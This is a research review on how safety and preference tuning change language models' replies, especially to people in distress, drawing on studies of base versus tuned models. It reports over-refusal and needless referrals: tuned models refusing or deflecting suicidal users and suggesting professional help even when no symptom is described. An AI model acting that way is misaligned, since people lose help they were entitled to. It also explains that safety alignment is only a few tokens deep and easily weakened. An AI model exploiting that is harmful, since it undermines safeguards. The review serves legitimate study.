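The same study shows that comparing token rankings can miss large differences between models. At the positions where the models diverged strongly, the trained model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time, and in this version it was in the base model's top three over 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would have classified very few of these positions as shifted. The result also fits the view that tuning hides knowledge rather than removes it, because the better solutions were mostly within the base model's reach. How far this holds depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that with one method for training models on maths, tokens that the base model had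 given a probability below one in a thousand became first choices more than ten times as often as with the other methods it tested.

None of this proves that readers lose anything in practice when a "However" shifts. A single slip can ruin a maths solution because it has one right answer, but a letter of comfort can reach the same thought in several ways. The man's reply might return to his plans two paragraphs later, and counting shifted words doesn't show whether it does.

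### Imitation changes what a model says

Later studies have applied the same comparison to other kinds of training. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used it on models they had trained to reason through puzzles and maths problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. They ranked each trained model's words using the model it had started from.

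| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after imitating solutions (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Imitation changed far more words than reinforcement learning did, and *Sparse but Critical* found the same on its maths problems, with changes spread over the whole reply. The figures for imitation are close to those for the Llama chat model, but the common shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid" instead of greetings and apologies. Zhang and colleagues concluded that imitation had taught the model what to say as well as how to present it. They based this on which words shifted most often, which is fairly loose evidence, and some of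 these words may only reflect common phrasing in the training text. The comparison does show that two models can have nearly the same share of shifted words when training has changed quite different things.

Example replies to people in distress have content as well as form, although practitioners often describe imitation as training in form, as *What Broke & Why* does. If nine out of ten replies recommend a therapist and none mentions that friends tend to drift away after the first year, a model that imitates them well will learn to recommend therapists and omit the point about friends. That would change what the model says, even if the model still contained that information.

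The finding that models agree more as a reply goes on doesn't hold for every kind of model either. Many current models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, measured how often 1.5-billion-parameter models without this training would have chosen a different token from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the reply, then climbed back to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement was most common at the start of sentences, on words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Some of it presumably comes from the difference in size, but a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the larger model much less, which suggests that size is not the main cause.

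Li and colleagues regard most of these words as stylistic, but a stylistic word at the start of a sentence often determines what follows. For example, "Alternatively" commits the model to offering another approach, and "However" commits it to offering reassurance.

### How much of tuning is superficial?

Counting words cannot separate a change of style from a change in how the model understands the text. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate them inside the model. Most of a language model consists of layers that turn the text so far into a long list of numbers. A final layer then turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The team kept all the base model's inner layers fixed and retrained only the final one, so that its predictions came as close as possible to the tuned model's:

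ΔW* = argmin Σₜ KL( softmax(Wₐ fₐ(xₜ)) ‖ softmax((W_b + ΔW) f_b(xₜ)) )

Here f is the inner layers, W is the final layer, a marks the tuned model, b marks the base model, and ΔW is the part that training may change. This training leaves the base model's inner layers unchanged, so they process the text as before. Chen and colleagues call what the model gains this way superficial knowledge.

For Llama 2, the new final layer accounted for all of the improvement in safety. The 7-billion-parameter base model complied with 66% of a set of harmful requests. With the new layer it complied with none, like the chat model. The new layer also accounted for all of the improvement on toxic language. It recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's improvement in maths, and 78% on a test of truthful answers. In the team's example, a problem about the price of pastries, the model with only the new layer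 set out the steps as neatly as the chat model but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct answer, 694.

The changes in the first ten or so tokens of a reply were the largest and the most superficial, since the new layer reproduced them almost perfectly but did less well on later tokens. The superficial part was also easy to remove and restore. When the team reattached the layer to a model that had lost its safety training, they recovered 88% of the effect without lowering the model's score on MMLU, the broad exam.

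This is probably the best evidence in this area that safety tuning could leave a model's knowledge of suffering intact. If changing the last step is enough to make a model refuse, refusing does not require changing how the model represents the person it is talking to. But the experiment shows only that such a change would be enough. Meta did not hold the inner layers fixed when it tuned the real chat model, so they may have changed in ways that refusing does not require. The team also tested safety on harmful requests, and refusing someone who wants to build a bomb is much simpler than answering someone who has just lost a child.

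A "superficial" change can also have large effects. The new final layer raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of truthful and informative answers from 34% to 66%. If changing the last layer can determine whether an answer is true, it can determine whether an answer to the man with nerve pain mentions the plans he will stop making.

Raghavendra and colleagues object to the hypothesis more directly. They trained base models from three families on increasing numbers of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with no sign of levelling off at a thousand. They also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. About 100 examples corrected most formatting mistakes, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. So LIMA's result may hold for format but not for the skills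 that people use an assistant for.

They then tested whether post-training affects how well a model takes in new facts. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote questions about them. They taught the facts to the base model and to a copy they had already trained to answer questions in steps. The trained copy learned the facts better and made better use of them, for instance to name the father of the singer with the year's most streamed song. Some of this advantage may come from being better at answering questions in general, since the trained copy got 32% of the direct questions right before learning the facts, compared with 8% for the base model.

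If training after pretraining can add facts, it does more than choose a format, and nothing in the hypothesis rules out that it could also damage facts the model already learned. It could add knowledge about suffering too. Training on replies written by palliative-care nurses, for example, might teach a model things about dying that patients rarely had the chance to write down. Differences between the base and tuned models would then reflect both knowledge gained and knowledge lost.

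Interconnects defends a position in between, which it calls the elicitation view: post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has, much as a Formula 1 team makes its car faster during a season without changing the engine or chassis. The essay's main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems now does more than imitation of millions of worked solutions, which would be strange if the model were learning the maths from scratch. But the essay rejects the word "superficial" because the resulting behaviour can be so different, and it acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

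The elicitation view seems the most plausible of the three, at least for behaviour that developers reward. Its implications for testimony are less comforting, because developers amplify what they want from an assistant, and few want it to talk like a patient in the third week of chemotherapy. Tuning would then leave what a model learned from such patients unchanged while making other kinds of response more likely.

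### Prompts about suffering

None of these studies set out to sample prompts about suffering. Lin and colleagues' 1,000 prompts cover everyday life, science, the humanities, finance, medicine, nature and ethics, and 200 of them are attempts to get harmful answers. A few may come from people in distress, but they would barely affect an average over 1,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues tested maths, toxic language, harmful requests and factual accuracy. Most of the other studies used maths and reasoning problems.

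The results could go either way. A reply to someone in pain might contain more shifted words than a reply about dogs, because words such as "sorry", "However" and "Instead" are among those that tuning changes most. But people on forums also say they are sorry when someone writes that her husband has died, so the base model might already rank "sorry" first in that context, which could make the reply look less shifted than average.

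Whether a change is an improvement may also depend on how answers are judged. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett) argues that tuned models' answers seem less varied than base models' largely because tuning drops irrelevant and unhelpful material and combines the content of several base-model answers into one longer reply. This could help the woman with the sister. A base model might mention the pattern of good and bad days in one answer out of five, while a tuned model might list it fourth every time. But a base model might also answer her with another woman's story of her own bad Sunday. Someone checking for relevance could easily mark that story as a failure to answer the question, even though it may contain more than any other answer.

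Lin and colleagues' comparison also runs in only one direction. The base model ranks the words the tuned model writes, so the test can show which of those words the base model would have been unlikely to choose, but not which of the base model's words the tuned model would no longer choose. To find those, the tuned model would have to rank the words of someone else's text, such as a diary by a person with chronic pain.

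## How far into a reply does safety training reach?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison using answers to harmful requests instead of diaries. They gave a tuned model and its base model answers that neither had written, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each position. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

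### Where tuned and base models differ

The models were Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with about seven billion parameters, in a base and a chat version. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and another model wrote a harmful answer to each. At every position t in these answers, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

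D(t) = Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) · log [ π(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π₀(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here π is the tuned model, π₀ is the base model, x is the request, y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer up to that point, and v runs over every token that could come next. Suppose the tuned model gives "I" a 96% probability of being the first word, as in "I cannot", and the base model gives it 5%. If we group all other words together, the divergence at that position is about 2.7. Fifty words later, if the tuned model gives some word 60% and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence is about 0.005.

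In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. Qi and colleagues use the term **shallow safety alignment** for safety tuning that changes the base model's predictions mainly over those first tokens, which is enough to start a refusal.

The tuned models nearly always started their refusals with the same few words. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". To find out how much safety depends on such words, the researchers began the base models' replies with them and had the models write the rest. They then used GPT-4 to judge how many of the replies were harmful.

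| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their replies were started for them with a five-word refusal, the base models were about as safe as the tuned ones, which gave harmful replies 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time without that opening. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and say they can't do something don't usually go on to do it.

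The low divergence later in the answers is evidence that tuning hid the base model's knowledge rather than removing it. If the chat version of Llama 2 had lost the base model's knowledge of a subject, the two models' predictions for how an answer on that subject continues should have differed more. Qi and colleagues also found that these shallow refusals are easy to weaken.

An average over 330 answers could still hide a loss of detail, because the few tokens that require real knowledge of the subject fall in different places in each answer. In a diary of chronic pain, they might be the tokens that describe the writer going back to bed on Sunday after a good Saturday.

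### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the model would still be certain to write the rest after that token. The whole answer is then impossible, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training that aims only to make the whole answer unlikely can therefore succeed without making the later tokens less likely.

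The usual training methods do little to change a model's behaviour beyond the start of a reply. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no examples of this to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human preferences scores the model on its own replies. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests start with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so there is little to penalise.

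Most of the words in a refusal come after the opening, and the model trains on those too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why these later words have less effect. Training on an example answer pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, and one with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01. After "I cannot fulfill your request", a base model already gives a high probability to something like the rest of the refusal, so it learns little from those words.

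The researchers checked this with the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off near one half. They also proved that if this probability is close enough to 1, later tokens contribute very little to training, whether the model learns by imitation or from preferences.

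The proof assumes a probability well above one half, and at one half the push is still half its maximum. The average probably combines some nearly certain words with others that had several plausible alternatives. The result therefore explains why the opening changes most, but it doesn't imply that the rest of the reply stays the same.

The same reasoning can apply to comfort. Suppose a woman writes that her husband died in March. A base model might reply in the voice of another widow, starting with "Mine went in the spring too". Developers train the model to start with "I'm so sorry for your loss" instead. After those words, the base model would already predict the sort of thing people write on condolence cards, so the training would mostly teach it the opening. The training would include no examples of what the other widow says after "Mine went in the spring too", so it wouldn't directly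 teach the model to change that continuation, though it could still change it by accident.

### Training that reaches further

Developers can make safety tuning reach further into a reply by training the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version further on 256 examples. In half of the training on these, the reply complied with a harmful request for 1 to 100 tokens and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its behavior on those the same. Afterwards, the model diverged much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. Its answers to ordinary requests got only slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

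Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect by changing the order of the training examples. Each example was a request with a safe and an unsafe answer. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer, before training, was already closer to the safe one. The researchers trained on the examples from easy to hard, in three stages, and measured how much less likely the training had made each token of an unsafe answer:

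δ(t) = log π_before(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_after(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Suppression is the natural logarithm of how many times less likely a token has become after tuning. Across 200 unsafe answers and three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after ordinary preference tuning and 9.0 after the staged version. A typical token had therefore become about 27 times less likely after ordinary tuning and about 8,000 times less likely after staged tuning. Staged tuning also cut harmful replies on three sets of requests from 23.5% to 9.9%, while scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about three points of those after ordinary tuning.

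Even the lower figure, a 27-fold drop per token well into the answer, is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary safety tuning only affects the opening. But Kumar and colleagues started from, and measured change against, versions of the models that had already lost their built-in refusals, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' divergences. Training in stages may also explain some of the extra depth. Preference tuning keeps a model close to a reference model, and after each stage the newly trained model became the new reference, so the model could move further in total over three stages.

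Deep suppression is good when the text is a recipe for a weapon, but it would be less desirable for testimony about suffering. If the training examples marked blunt accounts of despair as unsafe, this kind of training could make such accounts thousands of times less likely at every word, and giving the model a patient's own first sentence might no longer bring out the rest. None of these experiments used such examples, so whether this happens in practice depends on what developers' safety data contain.

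A model can also carry information about harm that has little effect on the words it writes. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. Every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of a reply, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activity there. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time in models from several developers, but it did much worse when it read the activity at the last word of the reply instead. This suggests that even deep into a harmful reply, the model still has the information that the reply is harmful, whether or not its next words continue it. The model may not use that information unprompted, though, and a general signal of harm is much cruder than knowing what a person in pain is going through.

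### How often models refuse people in distress

Some models refuse to help people who write about wanting to die, even though these people aren't asking for anything a model ought to refuse. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight tuned models roughly 3,200 real posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm from Reddit and other social media, and prompted them to reply with kindness and empathy. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to help, or if it offered only a disclaimer, a referral or generic words without engaging with what the person had written.

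Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused people in distress most often, in 20.9% to 28.4% of cases depending on where the posts came from. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, stayed below 3%. Outright refusal is therefore a problem in some small models but rare in most of the others.

These refusals seem to share a mechanism with refusals of harmful requests. Goel and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide, and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". They then measured how far each suicidal post moved a model's activity in that direction. The size of this shift predicted which posts the model would explicitly refuse, with a score of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1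 is perfect. It is reasonable to guess, then, that what Qi and colleagues found about harmful requests also holds for these refusals, and that the model still retains what it learned about despair when it refuses.

But fewer refusals did not always mean better replies. An AI judge checked every reply for 29 faults, such as inattention, stigma and wrong information. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 12.9% of the time, and 55.5% of its replies had at least one fault. When the prompt also listed the signs of suicide risk in the post, refusals fell to 1.2% but faulty replies rose to 71.8%. When the prompt instead contained a protocol written with clinicians, refusals fell to 1.4% and faulty replies to 2.6%.

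The protocol didn't change the model's weights, so Llama-3.1-8B was capable of these better replies all along. But for the most serious posts, the protocol scripts the reply almost sentence by sentence, including which number to give. It also rules out general advice and keeps the reply under about 150 words. A model could follow these instructions well even if it had learned very little about how despair feels from day to day. Such a reply may be right in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that the model still has what it learned from testimony.

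Some of the caution that users see comes from the app rather than the model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five widely used chatbots in their consumer apps with the same models accessed through the application programming interface (API) that software developers use. On questions that sought help or support, the models answered directly 91.2% of the time through the API and 72.4% in the apps, and otherwise refused or deflected. Apps can add their own instructions and filters to a model, and someone who had used only the app could easily mistake the effects of these for a loss in the model itself.

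The results for individual questions are more revealing than the averages. All five chatbots always gave a direct answer to someone worried about a suicidal friend, in the apps and through the developers' connection. When the person with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, the Grok app never answered directly in 100 attempts, although the Grok model did so every time through the developers' connection. A single question accounts for 215 of the 221 times that the models failed to answer directly through that connection. In it, a person who feels they have exhausted all options asks whether suicide may ever be justified. Of the help-seeking questions, this is probably the one on which accounts by people who have been in that position have most to offer. (A direct answer could also consist of little more than a helpline number, so even the high figures don't mean that a model had much to say.)

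### Where the referrals come

Models redirect people to professional help much more often than they refuse them. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 short statements covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, from none to severe. They gave these to eight tuned models and recorded whether each reply mentioned a mental health professional, a doctor or a helpline. All eight made far more referrals for a mild symptom than for no symptom. As symptoms became more severe than mild, referrals increased in some models but hardly increased in others. Every model suggested professional help in response to "My energy levels have not changed much".

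That is an extreme case of caution, but other research has found a similar mismatch between referrals and need. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk cases and missed more obvious high-risk ones.

On average, the first helpline number appeared 66% of the way through the reply. The models ranged from 49% for GPT-5-Mini to 86% for Gemma-3-12B, which wrote an average of 885 words before giving a number. A refusal usually comes in the first few words of a reply, but these replies engage with the person first and redirect them later.

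On one reading, safety tuning reaches further into replies about distress than into replies to harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues' explanation implies that training changes a reply most where the base model would not have predicted the next word. After three paragraphs about sleep habits, a base model might not predict a phone number, so training would have to teach the model to give one there.

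But the helpline could also follow from the way the reply opens. Web pages that give advice about depression often end with a number to call. Once a reply has begun as a list of advice, a base model may predict a number near the end without any safety tuning, just as it predicts the rest of a refusal that has already begun. Benson and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results fit either explanation.

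Referring people to help and refusing harmful requests seem to be separate behaviors. When Wu and colleagues trained models to answer as ordinary people, the models suggested seeking help much less often but still refused nearly all harmful requests. In Benson and colleagues' tests, telling models to play a fictional character cut referrals by more than half in most models. Even if developers had trained the models to refer people at many points in a reply, the behavior wasn't hard to suppress.

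The average reply in Benson and colleagues' tests was 358 words long, and a helpline number takes up only one sentence. That leaves plenty of room for other content, such as what people with insomnia say about being awake at four in the morning. We don't know whether models use the room this way. Many of the replies were dense lists of suggestions, and nobody scored them for whether they described the person's situation in a way that someone who had been through it would recognise.

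Older results aren't encouraging. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study of earlier chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, found that 79% of the answers encouraged people to seek help, but only 24% gave a crisis line. The chatbots' own systems flagged 19% as policy violations. Only 11% asked a follow-up question, though some of the queries were about methods of suicide, where caution is easier to justify. Without a follow-up question, a model has only the first message to go on, so even one that had learned a great deal about despair would have trouble identifying what applied to that person.

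*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes refusal, for users, as a process that starts with what they expect of the model and continues with what they do afterwards. It draws on a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16, all of them either mental health professionals or people who use language models for support. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes people who felt rejected by scripted disclaimers and felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". People who feel rejected may stop before asking the question that would have brought out what the model knows.

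All these figures concern suicide, self-harm, depression and anxiety. None of the studies measured how often models refuse or redirect people who write about a death in the family or about abuse, and those rates could be quite different. Few people would think a reply to a widow needs a helpline, so models may mostly change their tone with her. Someone who describes being abused as a child uses words that also appear in requests any model should refuse, so they might get more refusals than someone who is suicidal.

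Researchers could test this with Qi and colleagues' method by giving a base model and its tuned version a widow's account of her first year alone and measuring how much their predictions diverge at each word. If the divergence were high only in the first sentence, tuning would have changed mainly how the model begins a reply. If it rose again wherever she wrote something that only a bereaved person would think to mention, such as that she still buys her husband's brand of tea, the tuned model would be making different predictions about grief itself. The measurement alone wouldn't show whether the model had lost that knowledge or only learned to avoid saying such things.

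## Do base models express more distress than tuned ones?

Researchers can also give a base model and its tuned version the same opening and compare what each writes next. Soligo and colleagues did this with conversations in which a chatbot keeps failing at a task and becomes upset. The tuned version expressed less distress than the base model in two of the three model families they compared, and more in the third, Google's Gemma.

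### Frustration over impossible puzzles

The researchers first tested nine tuned models by giving them tasks and rejecting every answer. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without reaching 150 on the way. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a solution existed. Other tasks were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the most negative expression in each reply and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). The researchers counted a score of 5 or more as high frustration.

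Over eight turns of puzzles and rejections, more than 70% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's conversations reached high frustration, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply that scored 6 includes the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Replies at the top of the scale turn into capital letters and crying emojis. These scores measure wording, so they don't show whether a model feels anything.

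Much of the escalation came from Gemma continuing its own text. When the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies but kept the rejections, about 14% of its replies to puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversations. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", frustration scores stayed flat.

The scale seems reliable for large differences. A second judge model scored 78% of 260 replies within one point of the first. The scale is less reliable near zero, since one reply that scored 0 includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

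### Six models, the same openings

To compare base and tuned models, Soligo and colleagues took 20 high-frustration replies from tuned Gemma, ten to puzzles and ten to text questions. They cut each reply where emotional language first appeared. They also cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens, while the wording was still neutral. Claude then paraphrased these openings so they no longer sounded like Gemma. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, each with about 30 billion parameters, wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

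The three base models showed similar levels of frustration, with average scores of at most 1.5 on puzzles and between 1.5 and 2.3 on text questions. On the text questions, 14% of base OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, as did 8% of base Gemma's and 5% of base Qwen's. Post-training lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. From the neutral openings, high frustration appeared in 6% of tuned Gemma's continuations, 2% of base Gemma's, and none of tuned Qwen's or tuned OLMo's.

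The gap between 6% and 2% is uncertain. Each model wrote 50 continuations for each of ten neutral openings, so the percentages represent about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500, and one or two unusual puzzles could account for much of the difference. The researchers also paraphrased only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier turns were still in tuned Gemma's own words, which may have made it easier for that model to continue in the same way. But the direction of the result matches the much larger differences among tuned models under repeated rejection.

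This is evidence that tuning can change more than surface behavior. Qi and colleagues found that tuned and base models differ most in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Here, every model continued the same conversation from at least 20 tokens into the reply, and tuning still affected whether the continuation expressed despair. If tuning only made models more polite, it would be hard to explain why Gemma's tuning made such outbursts more common.

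### A repair with 280 pairs of replies

Soligo and colleagues then tried to make tuned Gemma calmer. They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Each of their 280 pairs had a calm reply c and a frustrated reply f to the same puzzle conversation x. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ( β · log[π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β · log[π(f | x) / π₀(f | x)] )

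where π is the model in training, π₀ is Gemma before the repair, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one.

Training for one pass on the 280 pairs cut the average rate of high-frustration replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, and two thirds of their frustrated replies scored just 3 for frustration, yet the training also worked on text questions and on much stronger outbursts. Scores on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

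The researchers trained other copies of Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, but this did not reduce frustration. Frustration rose slightly in a version trained on an enthusiastic teacher's replies. These copies wrote much longer answers, and the researchers suspect that the extra text gave them more room for emotional language. Imitation training also includes no frustrated replies for the model to learn to avoid.

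The repaired model could still write despairing text when the text it was continuing had already gone far enough in that direction, so the repair had hidden this way of writing without removing it. The researchers removed the last 200 tokens from replies that scored 7 or more and had the models continue them. High frustration appeared in 38% of the repaired model's continuations, about as often as in base Gemma's.

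The repair also changed more than Gemma's output. It used small add-ons to the model's layers, which the researchers tested on different sets of layers. Add-ons to the last 20 layers did little, while add-ons to layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as those to every layer. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had reproduced the refusals of Llama 2's chat version by retraining only the final layer. Making Gemma calm apparently took a deeper change than making Llama refuse, though the two teams used different models and methods.

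The researchers also looked for signs of emotion inside the model. They converted the activity in each layer into a score for every word in Gemma's vocabulary, then averaged the scores of about 1,200 emotion words, standardised against ordinary conversations. When tuned Gemma processed one of its own frustrated conversations, its anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. On the same text, the repaired model's average scores for negative emotions never exceeded 0.2. If training had only blocked the words at the last step, the middle layers' scores should have stayed about the same.

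These readings show which words the model's activity favours, so they can't establish that the repaired model understands frustration any less. The researchers also made the repair themselves, so it shows that a small amount of preference tuning can change activity in a model's middle layers, but not that developers' safety tuning usually does.

### Voicing frustration and knowing what people suffer

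The comparison of base and tuned models measured only the distress they expressed, not what they had learned about suffering. Gemma's outbursts are about its own failures at arithmetic, so they are weak evidence of whether it has learned why a woman with chronic back pain cancels lunch the day after a dance. A model could have learned this and never express distress of its own, like a good helpline volunteer. It could also express distress over arithmetic without having learned anything about back pain.

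The emotional-understanding test comes closer to measuring knowledge, and the repair didn't lower Gemma's score on it. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could identify emotions about equally well from the internal activations of the base and tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, even when the text was a clinical description that named no emotion. However, Soligo and colleagues gave the emotional-understanding test only to tuned Gemma and its repaired version, so it doesn't show whether Google's own tuning had removed any such knowledge.

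Even the frustration in the base models' output may have little to do with human accounts of suffering. The models were continuing a conversation between a user and an apologetic chatbot, so a good text predictor would write what such a chatbot might say next. The results could be quite different if the prompt came from a patient's diary.

### Sadness and anger in stories

Fiction gives models a chance to write about people other than themselves. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off human stories at four points and had OLMo 32B finish them, using the base model and its versions after each stage of tuning. Most of the stories, 3,023 of them, came from *The New Yorker*. For every sentence, a classifier chose one of 28 labels, which the researchers grouped into families. These are the shares of sentences in the endings of the *New Yorker* stories:

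| Emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| Surprise, curiosity, confusion, realisation | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Fear, nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| Sadness, grief, disappointment, remorse | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 10.9% |
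| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 45.1% |

Tuning made the endings flatter overall, but the fully tuned model wrote over five times as many sad sentences as the base model and slightly more than the human authors. Soligo and colleagues tested the same two OLMo models and found that tuning reduced frustration. So tuning can make a model express less distress as an assistant while it writes more sadness for its characters.

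Gemma differs in the other direction. In a smaller comparison by Li and colleagues, the combined share of angry and surprised sentences fell from 55.1% in the base version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma to 32.8% in the tuned one. Gemma's tuning seems to have toned down its fiction even though it made the assistant more prone to outbursts. (The base-and-tuned comparison of outbursts used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so the match is looser than for OLMo.)

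The base model's 2.0% for sadness is probably too low. It received only the text of the story, while the tuned versions also received instructions to continue it in the same style. All the models generated text at a setting that makes unlikely words more common, which tends to degrade base models' writing more. Base OLMo's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors, so some of its text may have been rambling that the classifier labeled poorly. The classifier also missed all four examples of grief in its own test set, though it did better on sadness.

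The tuned versions all received the same instructions, so comparing them with one another is safer. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, sadness rose a little, anger and related emotions fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, and neutral sentences rose from 35% to 45%. The fall in anger may matter more for testimony than the rise in sadness. People who write about illness are often angry, for instance at an insurer or at a doctor who didn't believe them. A model that continued their accounts with plenty of sadness but little anger would misrepresent what being ill is like.

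Li and colleagues call the effect of tuning "narrative flattening", but the base models are a poor standard for how emotional a story should be. In the human authors' stories, 41.0% of sentences were angry or surprised. Tuning lowered this share from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen 2.5 32B, much closer to the human level. After tuning, OLMo's share was 20.7%, about half the human level.

The number of sad sentences in a story is also a poor guide to how it ends. A story about a dying father could contain many sad sentences and still end with a reconciliation at the bedside. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the plots of stories written by people and by GPT-4, now an old model. Two kinds of plot that end badly made up 14.6% and 9.3% of the human stories but 1.3% and 1.7% of GPT-4's. The study suggests that training on human feedback may have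 caused this tendency toward happy endings, but it did not test a base model.

### Illness, disability and heartbreak

The studies closest to real testimony have the same gap. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) had three tuned models write social media posts as people with disabilities or depression, and compared these with Reddit posts by people with disabilities. The Reddit posts often contained deeply negative emotions or language suggestive of depression. The models tended to leave this out and wrote overly positive accounts.

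Safety tuning is an obvious possible cause of this tone, but the models could also have learned it in pretraining. Bombieri and colleagues describe a long tradition of media stories that present disabled people as inspiring examples for everyone else. A model trained on many such stories and fewer posts by disabled people might write inspiring posts without any tuning. Running the same prompts on the base versions, where they exist, would help separate these explanations.

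When tuned models work from someone else's text, the changes are smaller. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models shifted the emotions in social media posts towards neutral, more so when replying to a post than when continuing it. Gemma preserved more negative emotion than the other models, as Soligo and colleagues point out. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), the model's contributions to shared stories were about a quarter of a standard deviation more positive than the human's.

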